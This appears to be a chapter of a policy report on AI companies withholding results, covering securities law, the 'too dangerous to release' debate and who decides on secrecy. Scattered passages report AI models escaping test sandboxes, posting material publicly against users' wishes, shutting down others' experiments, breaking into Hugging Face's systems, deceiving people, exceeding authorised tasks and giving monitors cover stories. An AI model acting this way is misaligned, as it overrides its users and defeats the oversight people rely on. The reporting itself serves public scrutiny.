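American law also limits what a company can say when it is about to sell shares. Before it publicly files its registration statement, it generally can't promote the offering, though it can gauge large investors' interest. When Anthropic announced in June that it had submitted a confidential draft, it added almost nothing except that it had not set the price or number of shares and that the sale would depend on market conditions. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* explains that a company must publish the filing at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors. Anthropic published its filing on 26 October, so it could start on 10 November at the earliest.

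These limits proved awkward for Google in 2004, when *Playboy* published an interview with Google's founders shortly before the company listed. Google added the whole interview to its prospectus to reduce the risk of a legal claim.

The rules don't stop a company from publishing research, and it can usually continue making the kind of factual announcements it already makes to customers and the public. In August, while its draft filing was under review, Anthropic announced that an unreleased Claude model had proved that at least 67.2% of the zeta function's zeros satisfy the Riemann hypothesis, up from the previous proven minimum of 41.6%. A cautious lawyer might still question why a company with no new product would announce a major mathematical proof in the week of its share sale.

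That may help explain why Alpöge, who had the full proof by 16 November, did not announce it until the day after trading began. If Anthropic had mainly wanted to raise its share price, it should have announced the proof before selling the shares. Alpöge may also have needed the time to prepare the announcement.

Companies also tend to be careful about public statements for 25 days after a listing, when dealers must still make the prospectus available to buyers. Anthropic's refusal to comment on the proof would fit this caution. But Anthropic published its lattice papers during the same period, so the law did not prevent it from speaking publicly.

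### What a listed company must say about a secret

A listed company doesn't have to tell investors everything that would interest them. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the US Supreme Court said that silence is not misleading unless the company has a duty to disclose. In a 2024 case about the infrastructure company Macquarie, it confirmed that investors can sue over half-truths but not pure omissions under the main anti-fraud rule.

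Nasdaq, where Anthropic's shares trade, has a stricter rule. A company must promptly disclose information that it would reasonably expect to affect its share price. It can wait if disclosure would damage its plans and it is able to keep the matter confidential. If rumours move the price, it may have to make a clear announcement. Anthropic released the lattice papers on a day when rumours seemed to be moving its share price.

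Suppose the meter company is listed and decides to keep its faults secret while manufacturers repair them. It would have to follow several rules in the meantime:

- It couldn't tell a favoured investor about the faults unless that person agreed to keep the information confidential.
- Employees who knew about them couldn't trade its shares, if the news was important enough to affect the price.
- It couldn't tell investors that it had found nothing serious.
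- It couldn't describe a danger as something that *might* happen if it already had.

Alphabet got into trouble over the last of these. In March 2018 Google discovered a flaw in its social network, Google+, that had exposed users' personal data. It fixed the flaw but kept quiet until a newspaper revealed it that October. Alphabet had meanwhile told investors that its risks hadn't materially changed. An appeals court allowed shareholders to sue over this in 2021, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million. A developer that withholds a dangerous finding therefore has to check whether the finding makes its earlier warnings to investors misleading.

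Companies also don't have to put classified information in their filings. Since 2023, they can also delay reporting a serious cyberattack if the attorney general decides that disclosure would endanger national security or public safety. A company that finds a weakness in widely used cryptography hasn't suffered an attack, so that exception wouldn't obviously cover it. A similar exception for dangerous research would let a company delay disclosure without guessing how a court might rule years later.

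Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic knew about the cryptographic weaknesses it hasn't disclosed when it sold its shares. Even if it did, investors who sued would have to show that the finding mattered to the company's value and that Anthropic's silence had made some other statement misleading.

### False claims about AI

Regulators are more likely to act when a company claims too much. In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) announced settlements with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, over false claims about their use of AI. The firms paid a combined $400,000. Delphia had said it used clients' data to help its software pick investments, but it hadn't.

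In a more serious case, Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, raised more than $42 million and told investors that AI completed customers' purchases. In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors charged him with fraud, alleging that workers in the Philippines and elsewhere had completed the purchases by hand and that the true automation rate was effectively zero.

These cases deter the crudest lies. Regulators can also demand internal records, so they can test a claim even when the company has withheld the evidence from critics. But the claim must be definite enough to be false, such as "Our AI completes 90% of purchases." A statement like "We've seen something that will change everything" probably doesn't qualify, because courts tend to treat vague boasting as something no sensible investor would rely on. Hinting at a secret breakthrough is therefore legally safer than giving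 a number.

### How investors reacted to the Riemann proof

Anthropic's shares fell on the day that Alpöge announced the proof, and were soon below the price at which the company had sold them.

| Date in 2026 | News | Anthropic shares | Nasdaq index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 November | Trading began | Sold at $83, closed at $97.17 | Down 2.3% |
| 20 November | Riemann proof | Down more than 11% | Down more than 3% |
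| 24 November | No new result | Low of $76 | – |
| 30 November | Cryptography rumours, then the lattice papers | Up 15.86% | Up 1.45% |

The first day's prices come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026), and the figures for the next day's falls come from Slashdot's *Anthropic Shares Tank After Huge IPO As the Nasdaq Erases 2026 Gains* (2026).

The proof didn't cause all of the fall on 20 November. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026) reported that the shares were already down 6% before the market opened, and that investors were selling shares in AI companies generally. The following Monday is a better test, because traders had the weekend to read about the proof. *Anthropic Fizzles While the Market Sizzles* (Moadel, 2026) reported that companies that supply AI infrastructure surged that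 day while Anthropic slid. *Anthropic Stock Slumps Below IPO Price* (Tangermann, 2026) reported the low on Tuesday. Analysts blamed an overpriced offering and the risk of a slowdown in data centre construction.

The psychologist and AI critic Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, thought investors had understood the proof correctly. He quoted Jeremy Kahn's remark that solving the hypothesis doesn't help anyone negotiate a contract or work out a company's tax. Marcus added that the shares had hardly moved in after-hours trading, but he wrongly believed that the news had come out only then. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic researcher says Claude solved math’s greatest riddle* (2026) reported the news at 1:46 p.m. New York time, and mathematicians had it even earlier, so traders had already had hours to react.

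His main point is still persuasive. The prize for solving the Riemann hypothesis is $1 million. At its third-quarter sales rate, Anthropic took in that much about every eight minutes.

Traders on prediction markets did change their minds. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Patrick McKenzie, who noticed that they had raised the odds of somebody settling P versus NP, another famous problem, before 2028. The odds went from 5% to over 50% in about a week. Mowshowitz considered this an overreaction, but it suggests that people willing to bet money thought the proof was important evidence about AI's mathematical ability, even though investors in Anthropic thought it mattered little to the company's profits.

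The rumours about cryptography seemed to raise the share price far more. It rose 10.98% on Friday 27 November, the day after Aaronson's blog post, and 15.86% the following Monday, a total of about 29% in two trading days, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026). Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Spiking as Rumors Fly That It's Discovered Something Earth-Shaking*, attributed much of the rise to the publicity. If he was right, Anthropic got the benefit of an announcement before telling competitors anything.

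The rise may have had other causes. Amodei published a proposal for federal regulation on the same Monday, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 11.4% Alongside CEO’s Federal AI Proposal* (2026). The shares had also just fallen a long way, and bargain hunters may have been buying anyway. By 3 December the shares had reached a record high, according to *AKTIE IM FOKUS* (2026), a German market report. By then investors could read that the lattice papers posed no practical threat, but they also knew of a second discovery.

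There have been too few days of trading to separate these effects. Anthropic's shares moved by more than 10% on at least three of their first seven days, so a 2% or 3% reaction to the Riemann proof would have been undetectable. The evidence rules out a large, lasting jump caused by the proof, but not a small one.

A developer can probably delay a purely mathematical result for a few weeks without upsetting its shareholders. Withholding a result that customers would pay for would be much more expensive, as Anthropic discovered when it held back the first Claude in 2022.

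## Is "too dangerous to release" a warning or an advertisement?

Refusing to release a model can make it seem powerful, and investors reward companies that seem to have powerful models. OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019 because people might misuse it, and Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 for a similar reason. Critics suspected both companies of seeking publicity, though the evidence of danger was much stronger for Mythos Preview than for GPT-2.

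### GPT-2 in four stages

GPT-2 wrote passages of English by predicting one word after another. OpenAI trained it in four sizes, measured in parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and released them one at a time. Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found text from the three larger versions.

| Released in 2019 | Parameters | Share of the full model | Credibility out of 10 |
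|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | – |
| May | 355 million | 23% | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 50% | 6.72 |
| November | 1,558 million | 100% | 6.91 |

In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI worried that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others and mass-produce spam or abuse. It published a paper on the method but withheld the training data, the training code and the larger models. OpenAI called this decision an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the work. It hoped that few would do so at first, which would give the field time to discuss the risks. The phrase "too dangerous to release" came from press coverage and doesn't appear in OpenAI's post.

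By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2. Some developers of similar models imitated OpenAI's caution. AI21 Labs, for example, released only a small version of its text generator. The chipmaker Nvidia trained a version of GPT-2 more than five times as large as OpenAI's biggest. Late that month two graduate students at Brown University let anyone download their own approximate copy of the full-sized model, which OpenAI was still withholding. They estimated that the computing cost about $50,000.

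OpenAI's research partners showed that misuse was possible. In one Cornell study, 72% of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from The New York Times, though a person had picked the better GPT-2 samples. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute trained versions that wrote propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. But when OpenAI released the full model in November, it had seen some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but no actual cases. It admitted it could not be aware of every threat.

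Accusations of hype came within days of the first announcement. Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at Nvidia, accused OpenAI on Twitter of hyping its work and spreading fear. In TechTalks' *Why OpenAI's fake news warnings are a bit overblown* (2019), the computer scientist Zachary Lipton called the results "interesting but not surprising" and said any of dozens of laboratories might have produced them within a month or two. The EFF, a digital rights group, objected that OpenAI had hinted at danger without backing it up. The Next Web suggested that an accurate headline would have said only that OpenAI had improved a text generator. In August, Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, still doubted that the release deserved so much fanfare, according to MIT Technology Review.

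Other people thought the advance was real. In KDnuggets' *OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), a former OpenAI intern recalled searching his own model's output for a single plausible sentence in late 2016, and said the quality of GPT-2's stories shocked him. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision to withhold the model, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth.

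Lipton was roughly right about the competition, although a public copy of the full model took six months to appear. OpenAI's motives are harder to judge. It had nothing to sell in February 2019, but it set up a for-profit arm the following month and Microsoft invested $1 billion in July, so fame was useful to it. The lack of misuse shows that the danger from GPT-2 was small, but OpenAI's staff couldn't have known that in advance.

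### Restricting Claude Mythos Preview

Few companies copied staged release. According to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, companies mostly tested their models, added safeguards and then released them. Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, three of the seven people who signed OpenAI's GPT-2 announcement, later co-founded Anthropic.

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos widely on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour safety review. A misconfigured website revealed the model to the public in March. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* quotes a leaked draft blog post's prediction that such models would exploit flaws far faster than defenders could respond.

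Anthropic officially announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. It published a 244-page report on the model's abilities and risks, *System Card* (2026), but did not put the model on general sale. Instead it offered access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. They could use Mythos only for cybersecurity, under the programme described in *Project Glasswing* (2026).

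Anthropic said Mythos had found thousands of serious software flaws that the developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been there for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Mythos could also write programs that exploited such flaws. In a test on the Firefox browser, it produced 181 working attacks, whereas the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 had produced two in several hundred attempts.

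When Anthropic turned the Firefox work into a standard test, it left out the layer of protection that normally isolates a web page from the rest of the computer. Nearly every successful attack relied on the same two bugs, which have since been fixed. When Anthropic removed those bugs, Mythos still did much better than the older models.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the programme. It wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that a general release would require highly robust safeguards, which it had not yet built and, as far as it knew, no other developer had either. One week later it released Claude Fable 5 to the public.

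Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, the new version for approved users, but has filters that pass any request that looks risky to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) lists the topics that trigger the filters, including hacking, biology and chemistry. The filters also catch attempts to train a competing model on Fable's answers, so they protect Anthropic's business as well as the public.

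### What outsiders confirmed and disputed

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview in April. The main test was a 32-step attack to take over a simulated company network that no one was defending. AISI estimated that this would take a person 20 hours. It reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that Mythos completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

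Mythos failed on AISI's second network, which included industrial equipment. The simulations also lacked the security software that many real networks have, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos could attack small, poorly defended networks once it had access to them, but could not say whether it could attack well-defended ones.

Journalists drew different conclusions from this report. Tom Quinn wrote that it was too early to judge the "much-hyped" model, while Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* treated the same test as a warning. Both had a point, because poorly defended networks are easy to break into and many organisations have them.

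The next test supported the warning. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that by mid-May a newer version had completed the first network in 6 of 10 attempts and the second in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, luck could explain the improvement on the first network. The result on the second is stronger evidence, because no model had completed that network before.

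AISI's results also showed that Anthropic was not far ahead. In November 2025 the institute had estimated that AI's hacking abilities were doubling every eight months. By February it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 exceeded even the faster trend. The newer Mythos did better than GPT-5.5, but both companies' models posed a danger.

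Software maintainers had noticed the change themselves. Greg Kroah-Hartman, the Linux developer, said that AI-written bug reports had been obviously wrong until about a month before he spoke, when "the world switched". Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, was spending hours a day on such reports. Both men were describing AI tools in general, so their experience supports the warning about hacking better than it supports any claim that Mythos was unique. Anthropic's own examples are easier to attribute to Mythos. The developers of OpenBSD and two other systems fixed the flaws that Anthropic described publicly, and Anthropic posted hashes of the details of many unfixed ones.

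Outsiders disagreed more about whether the safeguards on Fable 5 were good enough. On 12 June, three days after the release, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had found a way around the safeguards, but that it revealed only minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. It added that outside testers, including AISI and the US government, had helped to attack the safeguards for thousands of hours in total without finding a method that worked broadly.

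The government had not given Anthropic specific details of its concern, so outsiders can't tell which side judged the risk better. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) records that access returned the next day.

### The charge of fear-based marketing

An essay in Quanta Magazine (2026), published three days after the Mythos announcement, argues that companies gain by making their products sound frightening, which it calls "the best advertising money can't buy". System cards look like the list of side effects that comes with medicine, but companies publish them by choice. The essay's example is a story from OpenAI's GPT-4 system card that the historian Yuval Noah Harari has repeated to large audiences. OpenAI left out the prompts and other help that people had given the model, so GPT-4 seemed to have acted more independently than it had.

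Fortune (2026) called fear "pretty effective marketing", but acknowledged that the fear of Mythos might be justified. Heidy Khlaaf complained that Anthropic used safety as a veneer in its marketing.

Anthropic's behaviour gives sceptics many reasons to doubt its warning. The Mythos system card describes the risk of catastrophe as low, and a footnote says that the company's safety policy did not require it to restrict the model. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Around the start of June, the company submitted a confidential draft filing for a share sale. Just over a week later, it was selling Fable 5 at twice the price of Opus and telling customers that the safeguards it had recently described as missing were now good enough. Some of the same people had issued a similar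 warning about GPT-2, and nothing terrible had happened.

The June timing is the most awkward part. Anthropic must have had Fable's safeguards nearly ready on 2 June, because it could not have built and tested them in a week. It may have been able to release Fable when it did by giving up on precision. The 2 June post said it was hard to make safeguards both strong and precise, and Fable 5 launched with filters that also blocked some harmless requests. Dianne Penn, a product manager at Anthropic, told Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, that the company released Fable when it did because it felt more confident in its safeguards. The two statements gave customers little explanation of what had changed.

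Some of the charge is weaker than it looks. Anthropic's card discloses when people prompted alarming behaviour, unlike OpenAI's account of GPT-4. In its most memorable story, an early version of Mythos broke out of a restricted test computer and emailed a researcher, who was eating a sandwich in a park. The card explains that a simulated user had told the model to escape and send a message. The model also posted details of its method online, which nobody had asked it to do. The card includes results that make Mythos sound less impressive, such as an outside test in which it found no new way to escape from a properly configured and updated system.

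The comparison with GPT-2 is also incomplete. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Mythos* that OpenAI took a general precaution because it didn't know what effect GPT-2 would have, whereas Anthropic had a specific danger in mind. The programmer Simon Willison agreed that calling a model too dangerous was "a great way to build buzz", but expected that the caution was warranted this time.

Anthropic also had easier ways to advertise a good model, such as letting everyone try it, as OpenAI had done with ChatGPT. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* mentions that some Anthropic investors wanted Amodei to talk less about AI's dangers, so they presumably didn't think fear was good for sales. Another investor found the warnings credible.

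### Evidence that could separate the two

A company that only wanted publicity would prefer a warning that was cheap, brief and hard to check. Five questions help to identify one.

| Question | GPT-2 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Did independent tests support the claim? | Partly: the text was convincing, but other groups could soon produce it | Mostly: AISI confirmed the ability to attack weakly defended networks |
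| Did the developer give up revenue? | Little, since it had no product to sell | Some, for nine weeks |
| How long did the restriction last? | Nearly nine months | Nine weeks for Fable 5; the version with fewer safeguards is still restricted |
| Did harm follow wider access? | OpenAI found no strong evidence of it | Unclear |
| Did the developer keep using the model? | Yes, for research | Yes, extensively |

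The revenue that Anthropic gave up is hard to estimate. Anthropic offered partners up to $100 million of free use, after which they would pay $25 for every million tokens (word fragments) that Mythos read and $125 for every million it wrote, five times the price of Opus. A model this expensive might have had few customers, and perhaps Anthropic didn't have enough computing power to offer it to everyone. Two months later, Fable 5 cost two-fifths as much, so Anthropic may have lost less by waiting than it seems. The free use also gave large companies a chance to become regular customers.

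A short restriction is not necessarily a bad sign. Anthropic said in April that general release depended on better safeguards, so outsiders could hold it to that condition, although Anthropic alone decided when it had been met. The nine weeks were also long enough to do some good, as the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by early June. But Anthropic acknowledged that checking and repairing the flaws had become the bottleneck, and many were probably still unrepaired when Fable 5 came out.

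OpenAI eventually released the full GPT-2 without safeguards, and the lack of serious misuse is good evidence that the model was not very dangerous. Anthropic, however, has never released a Mythos model to the public without safeguards, so if nothing terrible follows from Fable, an outsider could not tell whether the danger was exaggerated or the safeguards worked.

The Hacker News' *Claude Used to Automate Exploitation and Data Theft Across Multiple Victims* (2026) describes misuse of Claude since then, in attacks that Anthropic itself reported in September. Criminals had used older Claude models in similar ways in 2025, so this alone doesn't show that releasing Fable 5 made such misuse worse. In November, Markovic's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reported that Google's security teams had found an attack system that exploited known flaws without human input.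 That supports Anthropic's forecast about AI in general, but it is weaker evidence about Mythos, which other companies' models had begun to approach within weeks.

Anthropic's own use of Mythos fits a fear that criminals would misuse it, but fits less well with a fear of the model itself. While working for Anthropic's staff, early versions posted internal material publicly against a user's wishes and shut down other people's experiments. Anthropic reported these incidents, judged the overall risk very low and continued using the model. Someone who thought the model's own behaviour was the main danger would have expected a longer pause.

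### OpenAI's Astra delays

OpenAI went further in August 2026 by restricting its own work. It announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, a model it was still developing. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reports that OpenAI slowed development and paused internal activities that didn't meet stricter security rules, as its safety framework required. The concern had a precedent, because other OpenAI models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face's systems a month earlier.

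Pausing internal work hurts a company more than delaying a sale, because the company loses research time as well as revenue. A pause is therefore better evidence of sincerity than anything Anthropic gave up over Mythos. Anthropic said that same month that it didn't need to pause, provided it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report.

But OpenAI also had practical reasons for caution. Andrew Freedman of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom told Axios, in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, that more researchers would have left OpenAI if it had not paused, though he considered the pause a legitimate effort. The delay was short, since OpenAI released the first Astra model on 3 September.

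Later that month OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported on 28 September that the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. According to The Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks people had authorised.

This was a poor advertisement. A customer might pay extra for a model that can find flaws in any operating system, but few want one that lies to them and exceeds its instructions. OpenAI still had a commercial reason to hold the model back, because an unreliable product could drive customers away. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so it gave up only weeks of sales.

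### How a warning can be sincere and profitable

The ability that makes a model dangerous is often the one customers want. A bank will pay for a model that finds flaws in its software, and a criminal could use the same model to break in. Anthropic could have used duller language to describe the flaws Mythos found, but it couldn't have explained the danger to banks and software companies without also telling them what the model could do for them.

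Making money from a warning is weak evidence of bad faith. If 90% of sincere warnings about powerful models benefit the company, and so do 90% of insincere ones, knowing that a warning was profitable doesn't help a reader judge whether it was sincere. A warning that cost the company money would be more informative.

People in the same company can have different motives, so the decision to withhold a model could be sincere even if the announcement is exaggerated. A researcher may be frightened by a test result, a manager may restrict the model, and a publicist may choose the most dramatic example for the announcement.

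Profit is more likely to distort which warnings people hear. A company gains more by announcing that its model can defeat the world's best security than by announcing that the model makes mistakes in medical records, even if the mistakes harm more people. The first kind of announcement may lose its advertising value as restricted releases become routine. CSET's *‘Too Dangerous to Release’ Is Becoming AI’s New Normal* (2026) notes that companies already restrict other models, including GPT-Rosalind, because of similar concerns about biological research.

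Most people who receive a warning don't need to decide what motivated it. A hospital with outdated software, for example, needs to know whether AI can break into poorly defended networks, and AISI found that it can.

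## Who should decide what stays secret?

AI companies mostly decide for themselves what to withhold, and by late 2026 some of their staff were worried about the results. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told Axios that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies' best unreleased models could be released safely (Mills, 2026, *AI employees sound alarm*). Some people wanted to reserve future models for internal use, while others wanted the companies to stop training new ones.

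The sources said the most advanced models were hard to contain in tests, and sometimes hid their reasoning or gave the people monitoring them a "cover story". People who talk to journalists are probably more worried than their colleagues, so the sources' accounts are better evidence that the debate exists than of how many employees take each side.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company was also responsible for how it trained and used its models. The break-in at Hugging Face supports the spokesperson's point, since the OpenAI models that did it were unreleased at the time. Axios reported that in August Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity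 incidents.

### Models that only the staff can use

Companies use their unreleased models to help build the next ones, and this use worries many critics most. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed a law that would limit how fast AI could improve itself. It would also require risk assessments, outside audits and evaluators who work inside each company. One of his ideas is a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a company could use a new model to develop a more capable one.

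If a company builds a new model every four months, and each depends on the last, a three-month wait for each model would cut its output from three models a year to about 1.7. The effect would be smaller in practice, because staff could keep working with older models while they waited.

In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues that the public should have access to a model for at least 90 days before its developer uses it to build a successor. If a company doesn't trust a model with the public, he writes, it shouldn't trust the model to design the next one. He compares doing otherwise to deciding that a dog is too dangerous for the park and then leaving it at home with a baby.

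Patel's argument works well for a model that might deceive its developers, because that model could sabotage its successor. It works less well when the risk is misuse. A model that a determined stranger could trick into explaining how to make a biological weapon may be fairly safe with a few hundred vetted researchers. Patel answers that monitors too weak to catch such misuse would also miss a model acting on its own. That may be true of monitors, but a company might hold a model back only because its filters block too many harmless requests.

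Patel expects the gap between internal and public models to grow. Preparing a release takes staff away from research, and a company that expects AI to improve itself may care more about getting there first than about this year's sales. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, makes a similar proposal and uses a chart from METR's report to measure Anthropic's gap. The gap averaged about five points on an index of capabilities from late February to late September 2026, or 5.4 counting the period when Fable 5 was unavailable. The government order that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 for the public therefore widened the gap.

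### The case against secret development

In AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (April 2025), former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo predicted that the first company to build AGI would keep it secret for months while using it to build something better. He defines AGI as AI at least as good as the best humans at every intellectual task. He guessed that companies then typically announced a new capability three to nine months after they first had it.

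Under such secrecy, perhaps a few dozen people would check whether the AI could be trusted. Company leaders and a few officials would then decide which warnings to take seriously. Kokotajlo thought the most likely outcome was that they would wrongly conclude the AI was safe. Outside scientists couldn't correct the mistake because they wouldn't have seen the model or the argument for its safety.

Even if the AI was safe, the same small group would have enormous power. Kokotajlo worried that well-meaning leaders might be tempted to hold on to that power, for example because they feared a trial over earlier reckless decisions. Voters and legislators could do little about a system they didn't know existed.

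He didn't want companies to publish everything. Under his proposals, a company would:

- post its best internal test scores once its models reached a set level;
- give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to the models its staff use;
- publish its argument that the models are safe, and let employees criticise it without asking permission.

Terrorists still wouldn't get the model's weights.

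The main objection is that leaks and published scores would help spies and make rivals hurry. Kokotajlo used to agree, but came to think rivals would be racing as hard as they could anyway. He also expected the Chinese government to find out by spying, just as Stalin knew more about the Manhattan Project than the US Congress did.

That answer is less convincing for competitors who are worse at spying. A smaller American company, or a group that gives its models away, might learn a lot from a leaderboard even if Chinese intelligence would learn nothing new from it. But the risk of leaks is still a fairly weak objection to his plan. If 10,000 people had monitored access, some would certainly talk, but most of what they could reveal about the model's abilities would already be public.

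Events since then have only partly matched his forecast. Anthropic and OpenAI announced what their unreleased models could do in mathematics, and Anthropic let METR study its internal data. But METR's readers could not see most of the important evidence, and no company has given thousands of outsiders access to its best internal model. Kokotajlo said he was not confident in his argument and even less sure of his policies.

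### Four possible deciders

| Who decides | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The company | It knows the result best and can act at once | It may profit from silence or from publicity |
| A company review board | It can question managers before they publish | Managers can ignore it or close it |
| The government | It has legal powers and secret intelligence | It may want to use the result itself |
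| An independent expert body | It has no product to sell | It needs somebody to give it access and authority |

Companies sometimes hold themselves back. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow for more security. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei also disclosed a training delay. But outsiders learned of this from the company and had no say in how long it lasted.

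In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to leaving such choices to Amodei even if his concern is genuine. Anthropic was leading the race at the time and preparing to sell shares. The objection would apply to any company in that position, however honest its managers were.

A review board can add a second opinion. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, suggest that a board could write a policy on information hazards, review individual papers and models, or commission someone else to do so. DeepMind's review committee played a key role in the release of AlphaFold, its program for predicting the structure of proteins.

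Boards have also failed. Google closed an advisory council a week after announcing it because of protests about some of its members. Nine of the eleven members of a board at Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, resigned in 2022 after the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them. Schuett and colleagues add that a weak board can make things worse if other teams rely on it and check less carefully. A board is therefore much more useful if its decisions bind the company and its members can see the evidence.

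A government can force a company to comply, but GCHQ and the NSA both had their own reasons for keeping cryptographic discoveries secret. Courts may also limit a government's power over publication. In 1979 an American judge blocked *The Progressive*'s article on the hydrogen bomb for about six months, and the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. The US government can order that a patent application be kept secret, but a company that wants to hide a method would probably not file one.

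Independent experts have less to gain from silence or publicity. The nonprofit that controls access to Microsoft's data on redesigned toxins already makes such decisions. But Microsoft gave it that role voluntarily, and METR could study Anthropic only because Anthropic agreed. An expert body with a legal right to see results would be in a stronger position, though its members would need good security and someone would have to choose them.

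Who should decide probably depends on what the company wants to withhold. A company that finds faults in electricity meters should be able to warn the manufacturers immediately, without waiting for a committee. But a company is a poor judge of whether to publish evidence that its own product harms people.

### The bird flu papers

Biologists tried outside review during a dispute over influenza research in 2011 and 2012. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin had each found mutations that helped viruses carrying a key protein from H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. Scientists use ferrets to study how flu might spread between people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread from person to person.

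The teams sent their papers to *Science* and *Nature*. The US government, which had helped fund the work, asked for advice from the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts. In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the main conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. It had never before asked for a paper to be censored in this way.

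The journals were willing to consider this if scientists and health officials who needed the details could still get them. Officials in countries with infected poultry, for example, might want to look for the dangerous mutations. But nobody had a system for deciding who should receive the details, and the government couldn't create a workable one in time. Export rules and freedom-of-information law made that harder to do.

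In January, 39 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in this kind of work, but the pause lasted a year. In February, participants at a World Health Organization meeting favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. The American board met again at the end of March to consider revised versions. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and by 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. Both appeared in full by the end of June.

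The board had some good reasons to change its mind. The revised papers were clearer about the risks and benefits, and Fouchier explained that the ferrets that caught his virus through the air had not died. But one member, Michael Osterholm, complained that officials had arranged the March meeting to produce that result. The American board was also not the only decider, because the Dutch government made Fouchier apply for an export licence before he could send his paper to the journal.

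The review got independent experts to read dangerous work before publication, and it made the researchers explain themselves better. Its biggest failure was that it came after the teams had finished their experiments and Fouchier had described his results at a conference in Malta that September, so the board could control only the details. The board also had no restricted-access system, so it had to choose between full publication and almost none. Microsoft avoided both problems with its DNA-screening research by involving outside experts early and arranging tiered access before publishing.

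The US government responded by requiring its agencies to review certain risky experiments on dangerous germs before and during the work. That would be harder to copy in AI, because a government can attach conditions to its grants, but the largest AI companies pay for their own research.

### What the law requires companies to disclose

The main AI disclosure laws cover models and their risks. They do not generally require a company to publish a research result, or even to reveal that it has one.

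| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What the public gets | What officials get | Does it cover models used only internally? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | The developer's safety framework, and a report on each new model it releases | Reports of serious incidents and summaries of risks from internal use | Yes, but the summaries are confidential |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Similar to California | Similar to California | Yes, through summaries to the regulator |
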